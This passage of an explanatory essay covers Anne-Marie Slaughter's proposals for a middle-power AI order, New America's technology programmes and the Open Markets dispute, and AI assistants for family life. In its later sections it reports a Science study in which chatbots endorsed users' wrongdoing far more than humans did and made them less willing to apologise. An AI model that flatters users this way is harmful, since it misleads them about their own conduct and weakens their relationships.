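The "representative" principle would change the most, because it lets a majority act over the objections of a minority. The board complained that UN bodies often interpret consensus as unanimity, so a few states can block everyone else. In a hypothetical M20 with exactly 20 members and a two-thirds rule, a proposal would pass with 14 votes, and blocking it would take seven members instead of the one needed under unanimity. Slaughter added that any majority must include large and small states, rich and poor ones, different regions, and both allies and non-allies of the great powers, so 14 wealthy democracies could not simply outvote the rest.

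Her column is more confrontational than the report. The board described its starting point as "not one of disruption" and kept the UN at the centre of the system. Slaughter suggested that middle powers use the General Assembly to bypass the Security Council, and develop practices that would in effect amend the UN Charter. She also argued that they should strengthen government networks such as the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, and that they would probably have to "work around the United States" to do so. This differs from her 2017 book, in which she wanted Washington to gain influence by joining its friends' networks.

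In March 2026 Slaughter returned to the subject in *Building the Middle-Power World Order*, a column written with Stephen Heintz, president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. It appeared after the United States had gone to war in what they called a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. They found little agreement on which countries are middle powers. One list had 53 countries, while one analyst concentrated on six "swing states": Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Slaughter's invitation list in January had named only three of those six.

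Slaughter and Heintz also accepted that middle powers could not found a new UN as the victors of the Second World War had. They proposed that a small group of committed leaders draft a credo, design institutions to match, invite others to sign, and have the plans ready for a large enough crisis. Their precedent was the planning for the UN, which began in 1941 after Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Atlantic Charter. This precedent supports the case for early planning, but the planners were great powers who could carry out their plan once they had won the war. By June 2026 Slaughter was suggesting in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Rise of Middle Powers* that a new order might already be taking shape.

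Neither column mentions AI by name, but applying the M20 to it is a reasonable inference, because the first column lists digital technology among the subjects that need common rules, and the UN board had asked for a timetable for a global architecture for AI. The General Assembly has already overruled Washington on AI once, when it appointed the members of the scientific panel, but that vote only settled who would study AI. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations, and if it voted to restrict what American companies may build, the United States would have to enforce the restriction despite having voted against it.

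### Who controls the hubs

Well before Slaughter proposed the M20, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) had challenged her view of networks in *Weaponised interdependence*. They name her among the liberal scholars who see globalisation as a web with so many paths through it that power comes from working with others. They argue that global networks usually become more centralised as they grow. Newcomers join the hub that already has the most members, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer, and nobody wants to leave unless everybody else does too. Most of these hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States.

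A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States could also collect information from the internet, but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's removal from it. A government therefore needs laws and agencies that can give a hub orders, as well as control over the hub.

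Slaughter is less naive about power than Farrell and Newman's summary suggests. Her 2017 book describes how a well-placed member of a network can control what passes through it, and in the 2022 podcast she said that power does not go away in networks and that a few portals have vast numbers of connections. Farrell and Newman disagree with her about whether other countries can build hubs of their own. In *The Middle Powers Step Up*, Gardels reports her recent view that cities, companies, regional bodies and middle powers are already forming hubs around trade, finance and technology. Farrell and Newman accept that networks can change in the long run, but expect established ones to resist challengers for years.

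AI gives their objection some force. Suppose a Canadian hospital relies on a model that runs on an American company's computers. If US law allowed it, the US government could demand the hospital's records from the company or order it to stop the service. The hospital could avoid both by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on machines in Canada. But the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). China could not switch off a copy the hospital had already downloaded, but the hospital would depend on Moonshot for a better version and would also need chips.

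Some middle powers have leverage over the supply of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. If a shortage of chips can hold China back, the countries that supply chipmaking equipment have considerable leverage. Japan and the Netherlands have already restricted that supply, but they did so alongside the United States. Using the same power against Washington would expose them to retaliation from a country they also depend on for defence. Brazil or Nigeria would bring votes and markets to an M20, but no comparable means of pressure.

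The M20 would therefore need its stronger members to take risks for the weaker ones. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) argues that Carney's approach logically leads to an agreement to help any middle power that a great power tries to coerce. It says such an agreement is unlikely soon because middle powers are too varied and too reluctant to upset Washington or Beijing, either of which could play them off against each other. When China put pressure on Japan over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, Europe and Canada showed no such solidarity. Carney had visited Beijing shortly before his Davos speech and agreed a "strategic partnership" with China.

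A narrower coalition might hold together better. The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* argues that middle powers are unlikely to sustain broad, values-based coalitions without Washington to coordinate them, but that some will probably cooperate where their national interests coincide. Turobov (2026), in *Engineering the post-American order*, recommends using supply-chain diplomacy to build a separate network for each field. For AI, that might mean starting with the few countries that make essential equipment and offering others access to computing power if they adopt common safety rules. Such a group would be much less representative than the M20, and it may not have long to form. Bremmer (2026) warns that the United States and China could lock developing countries into their digital systems before the middle powers act.

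## AI for public services, families and care

The proposals for networks and coalitions are about who should make the rules for AI. Slaughter has also worked on what governments and families should use technology for, first through New America's programmes and later in her own writing on care.

### New America's technology programmes

Public-interest technology means using technical expertise to solve public problems, for example as a software engineer for a city government or a charity. New America started a programme on it in 2017 with money from the Ford Foundation and the entrepreneurs Reid Hoffman and Todd Park, according to New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology*. In 2019, New America joined the Ford and Hewlett foundations in launching the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 21 colleges and universities that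 wanted to train engineers who understood policy and policymakers who understood technology.

The network's first grants, in 2019, paid for 27 projects. CSET's *Public Interest Technology University Network Receives $3.1 Million* lists the funders, who included the Ford and Hewlett foundations, the Mastercard Impact Fund and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. A second round in 2020 brought 25 more grants worth nearly $4 million, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost as Major Foundations Invest* (2020). By 2024 the US government had announced $100 million for the field. New America credits the network with an essential part in building the field, but it co-founded the network and so is judging its own work. A better test would be how many graduates took public jobs they would not otherwise have taken.

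The second programme, the Digital Impact and Governance Initiative, worked on digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems that many services can use, typically for proving identity, making payments and exchanging data. For example, if a state has one reliable way to confirm who somebody is, the offices that pay unemployment benefit and issue driving licences can both use it instead of building their own.

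The Ford Foundation (2021) gave the initiative $1 million to speed up open-source systems for the public sector. The initiative produced, among other things, My File, a platform for storing and sharing documents, whose code appears in Digital Government Hub's *Digital Impact and Governance Initiative (DIGI)*. Any government can copy open code, but it still has to run the system, secure it and get its own offices to accept the documents. Some of New America's work in this area was advocacy. Another $1 million grant, listed in the Gates Foundation's *New America* (2021), was meant "to build a narrative" in favour of American government investment in such systems in poorer countries. In New America's collection *Infrastructure for the Digital Age* (2024), the initiative was still asking experts in November 2024 whether the approach could work in the United States.

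Ukraine had gone much further. Its government built Diia, an app for public services, and added wartime programmes after the Russian invasion. Mamediieva reports that Ukraine rose from 102nd to fifth among 193 countries in the UN's index of online services between 2018 and 2024. New America's *Digital Public Infrastructure in Ukraine* describes Diia's rapid growth as one example of a worldwide shift in how to use technology for the public good.

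In a March 2022 column for Diplomatic Courier, *The Digital Government Agenda North America Needs*, Slaughter and her colleague Alberto Rodriguez Alvarez called on the United States, Canada and Mexico to improve their digital services together. They pointed to the pandemic, when American states that had already invested in cloud computing quickly set up call centres and paid out unemployment benefits, and Mexican cities texted health information to people without broadband. The three countries' trade agreement already committed them to share experience of digital government and to cooperate on opening up public data. The column mentioned Ukraine only briefly, as a digital battleground.

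This is an information network in the terms of her 2004 book. She and Rodriguez Alvarez compared it to the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which grew into the European Union. But that community had an authority that could bind its members, while the trade agreement's clauses mostly provide for talks between officials. The column also presents the American record favorably. It acknowledges that some benefits arrived late, but New America's own initiative held a panel on how to prevent "another unemployment insurance meltdown".

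### The Open Markets dispute

New America also took money from companies that its researchers criticised. Google and Schmidt's family foundation had given it a total of $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). Its Open Markets programme, led by Barry Lynn, argued that monopolies, including those of the big technology companies, endangered the economy and democracy. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. The statement temporarily disappeared from New America's website. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that his programme would have to leave, and on 30 August she dismissed him.

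Lynn said he lost his job because he had criticised Google. Fortune (2017) reports his claim that Google had specifically threatened to withdraw its funding over the statement. He had also written to Slaughter that he understood Google's reaction to be the reason for the separation.

In a statement published by New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for Lynn's removal "absolutely false". She argued that Google had known Open Markets' views for more than ten years. Her reason for the removal was Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". She had spent two months trying to turn the programme into an independent organisation under his leadership. Google told WIRED that its funding did not affect any think tank's personnel decisions.

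The emails that both sides released make it hard to separate Lynn's explanation from Slaughter's, though they do not prove that Google asked for anything. In 2016, when Lynn organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked monopolies, Slaughter told him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". In a later essay, quoted in LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research*, she explained that grants pay researchers' salaries and that, although donors could not control the results, New America had to maintain relationships with them. She had therefore wanted to see Lynn's press release before it went out. The collegiality she asked for partly meant advance warning, which she needed in part because donors might react.

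Lynn's team continued as the independent Open Markets Institute. The episode is also relevant to digital co-governance, because a civic group that depends on a company's donations may soften its position on the rules without the company asking it to.

### An assistant for the household

Slaughter co-wrote her work on AI and families with Avni Patel Thompson, who founded Milo, a company that sells an AI assistant for families. Patel Thompson therefore has a commercial interest in the idea, and the author notes under both of their columns name the company.

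*Can AI improve family life?*, a May 2024 column republished by the Diplomatic Courier, argued that the debate about AI had concentrated on jobs and neglected the family. American parents were working more while looking after children and ageing relatives, and most families could not afford the full cost of paid care. An AI assistant could take over the routine work of reading school emails, keeping the calendar and packing for trips. The column called this "anti-tech tech" because it would shield people from the messages and to-do lists that other technology produces and leave them more time for each other.

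The difficulty is that most household work is out of sight. Software can already turn a football club's email into calendar entries, but running a child's season also means finding the pitch, noting the shirt colour, signing up to bring snacks and starting again when the schedule changes. If one parent cannot attend a match, an AI assistant should alert the other. If neither can, it should find them a time to talk, because having somebody there may matter a great deal to the child.

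Much of this knowledge exists only in parents' heads. Slaughter and Patel Thompson hoped that developers could collect it and use it to train specialised family models. The data would be unusually intimate, showing who looks after whom, who forgets and what the parents argue about. Slaughter and Patel Thompson acknowledge that it would have to be collected carefully, but do not say who would hold it or what else the holder could do with it.

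Slaughter and Patel Thompson also drew on Brian Christian's work on turning care into a "reward function", the numerical score a model learns to maximise. A parent sometimes overrules a child for the child's own good, but a model rewarded for pleasing the child would never do so, and rewarding it for overruling the child might make it do so too often. They thought attempts to automate caregiving would help show which parts of it should stay human.

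### The match and the birthday party

Two years later, Slaughter and Patel Thompson turned from chores to judgement in *The intelligence that AI is missing*. In their example, a daughter has a football match from 3.30 to 4.30 on Saturday afternoon and a friend's birthday party from 3.00 to 5.00. They expect both ChatGPT and Claude to choose the match, because her teammates are counting on her and people should honour commitments. The chatbot might add that she could drop in on the party before or after the match, which would give her at most half an hour at either end, less travel time.

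The authors do not think this is bad advice, but they object that it comes from general statements about values on the internet. Most parents would instead start from their own relationships, which depend on a family's identity, experience and culture. One family might put the team first on principle, while another might know that the birthday girl is new at school and has invited only three children.

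Suppose the daughter plays, and the other family feels slighted. If her parent asks the chatbot whether that was the right decision, Slaughter and Patel Thompson expect it to offer more reassurance than a friend would. They think the parent should probably apologise, which could bring the families closer. They think chatbots lack relational intelligence, the ability to reason about and sustain connections between people over time. They blame how developers train models, first on internet text and then by rewarding the desired answer to a single question. This works well for code, which either runs or fails, but it may take months to find out whether an apology saved a friendship.

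However, missing information may explain part of the gap. A chatbot that has not been told about the new girl cannot take her into account, and neither could a wise stranger. It could ask, or learn about the family over several years, but then it would need the intimate data for which the 2024 column proposed no protection.

The evidence for excessive reassurance is much firmer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers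 had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of those.

In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and expressed regret over the lack of bins.

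Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a live chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

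In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. Yet participants rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return, so a company that trains its model on users' ratings will tend to make it more flattering.

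The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Companies have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

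The study supports the half of Slaughter and Patel Thompson's argument about reassurance but does not address the scheduling question. It relied on disputes in which human readers agreed that somebody had behaved badly. A parent who chose a football match over a party has done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that told her so would be correct, even if it would be kind of her to apologise. Low sycophancy is also not the same as relational intelligence, since a model that scolded every user would do very well on the Reddit posts.

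### Scoring a question without a right answer

Slaughter and Patel Thompson want benchmarks for relational reasoning like those for mathematics and coding. Developers would test leading models on dilemmas such as the match and the party, find where they fall short, and collect data about relationships that involve several people, conflicting values and long periods of time. Unlike a mathematics problem, however, such a dilemma has no single answer that everyone must accept, because two good families can settle it differently.

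If a benchmark's designers asked 100 parents and 60 chose the match, making that the correct answer would give full marks to a model that always recommended it, even though 40 parents would reject the advice. Models trained to do well on the test would learn the majority's values, which is close to the fault Slaughter and Patel Thompson already find in them. Asking users to rate the advice would be no better, since participants in the *Science* experiments preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise.

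A benchmark could more sensibly score how a model reaches its advice, including whether it asked what the daughter wanted and considered how the other family would feel. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective significantly less often, so graders can measure at least this. Designers could also change one fact at a time. If the friend has invited three children instead of thirty, or the team will forfeit without an eighth player, the advice should shift towards one side, whatever it was before. This could catch a model that ignores relationships without requiring designers to decide how much a family ought to value friendship over commitment. But somebody would still have to choose which facts should matter, and that choice will differ between cultures too.

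### Belonging and self-fulfilment

Slaughter's columns rest on a view of human nature that she developed with others. In *A Worldview of Care & a New Economics*, Garlow and Slaughter (2025) revised the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Maslow's pyramid places love and belonging above safety but below esteem, with self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's potential, at the top. Garlow and Slaughter put belonging and self-actualisation on the same level. A baby's first experience is usually connection to whoever cares for it, and growing up is a process of separating from that person. They argue that people need both throughout their lives. Slaughter and the social designer Hilary Cottam had named this kind of person *sapiens integra*, in contrast to *homo economicus*, the self-interested individual of economic theory.

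Garlow and Slaughter's evidence supports only part of this. Studies linking loneliness to poor health show that belonging matters a great deal, but not that it matters exactly as much as self-fulfilment. They offer the idea as a partial account for scientists to refine. In *Self-Actualisation & Care*, a March 2026 talk on Civic AI, Slaughter (2026) admitted that she was working with "a very simplified notion of Maslow".

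Garlow and Slaughter treat care as a relationship as well as a service, and use an example from the economist Tim Jackson to show what economic statistics miss. New parents who sit in a circle feeding their own babies add nothing to measured output. If each parent passed their baby to the next and charged for looking after the one they received, measured output would rise, though the babies would be no better off. An AI system designed only to deliver services could fail in a similar way. For example, it might send a grandmother a perfectly timed birthday message from a grandson who had forgotten the day.

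In her talk Slaughter welcomed the "6-Pack of Care", a framework that applies the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care to AI. She liked its picture of people and AI as a gardener and a garden that shape each other, because it was horizontal, like her own web. She wanted communities to shape AI locally and then connect in networks. But mutual influence can also do harm. In the *Science* study, people preferred flattery, which gives developers a reason to supply it, and the flattery made people less willing to resolve their conflicts.

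### Shorter hours and the care-plus economy

In her 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, Slaughter suggested that AI could raise productivity enough for a four-day week, a six-hour day or both, and let the vast majority of people work at least partly from home. She argues that employers should assume every worker will be a caregiver at some point, and that governments should build an "infrastructure of care" as they build roads and bridges.

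Higher productivity makes shorter hours possible but does not guarantee them. If an accountant can do five days' work in four, her employer can give her Fridays off, give her more clients or employ fewer accountants. Most parents would welcome the time. In a survey of about 5,500 parents of young children that New America published in 2026, 72 per cent wished they could spend more quality time with their children. But 52 per cent said that money was an obstacle, and a shorter week would help them only if their pay stayed the same.

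By 2026 Slaughter and Patel Thompson had also described a "care-plus economy", in which more people would work in teaching, therapy, ministry, coaching and crafts. They drew on the economist Alex Imas, who argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people may spend a growing share of their money on services that involve human connection. They presented this as a possible future rather than a forecast.

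Demand for care was already high in 2024, when Garlow and Slaughter's first column described a shortage of workers, chronically low pay and families who could not afford the full cost. AI could make care even less affordable. It may halve the time an accountant needs for a tax return, but it would not shorten the time a carer spends sitting with a frail parent. If accountants' pay rises with their output, care workers' pay must also rise to keep them from leaving, and families will pay more for the same care. If AI instead pushes office workers out of their jobs, more of them will compete for care work, which could hold down its wages. In either case, good care jobs would probably depend on public money. Garlow and Slaughter support such spending, calling for adequate wages for paid carers and financial help for unpaid ones.

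The growth of care work would also limit the spread of remote work. A therapist can see clients by video, but somebody has to be in the room to bathe a patient or comfort a toddler.
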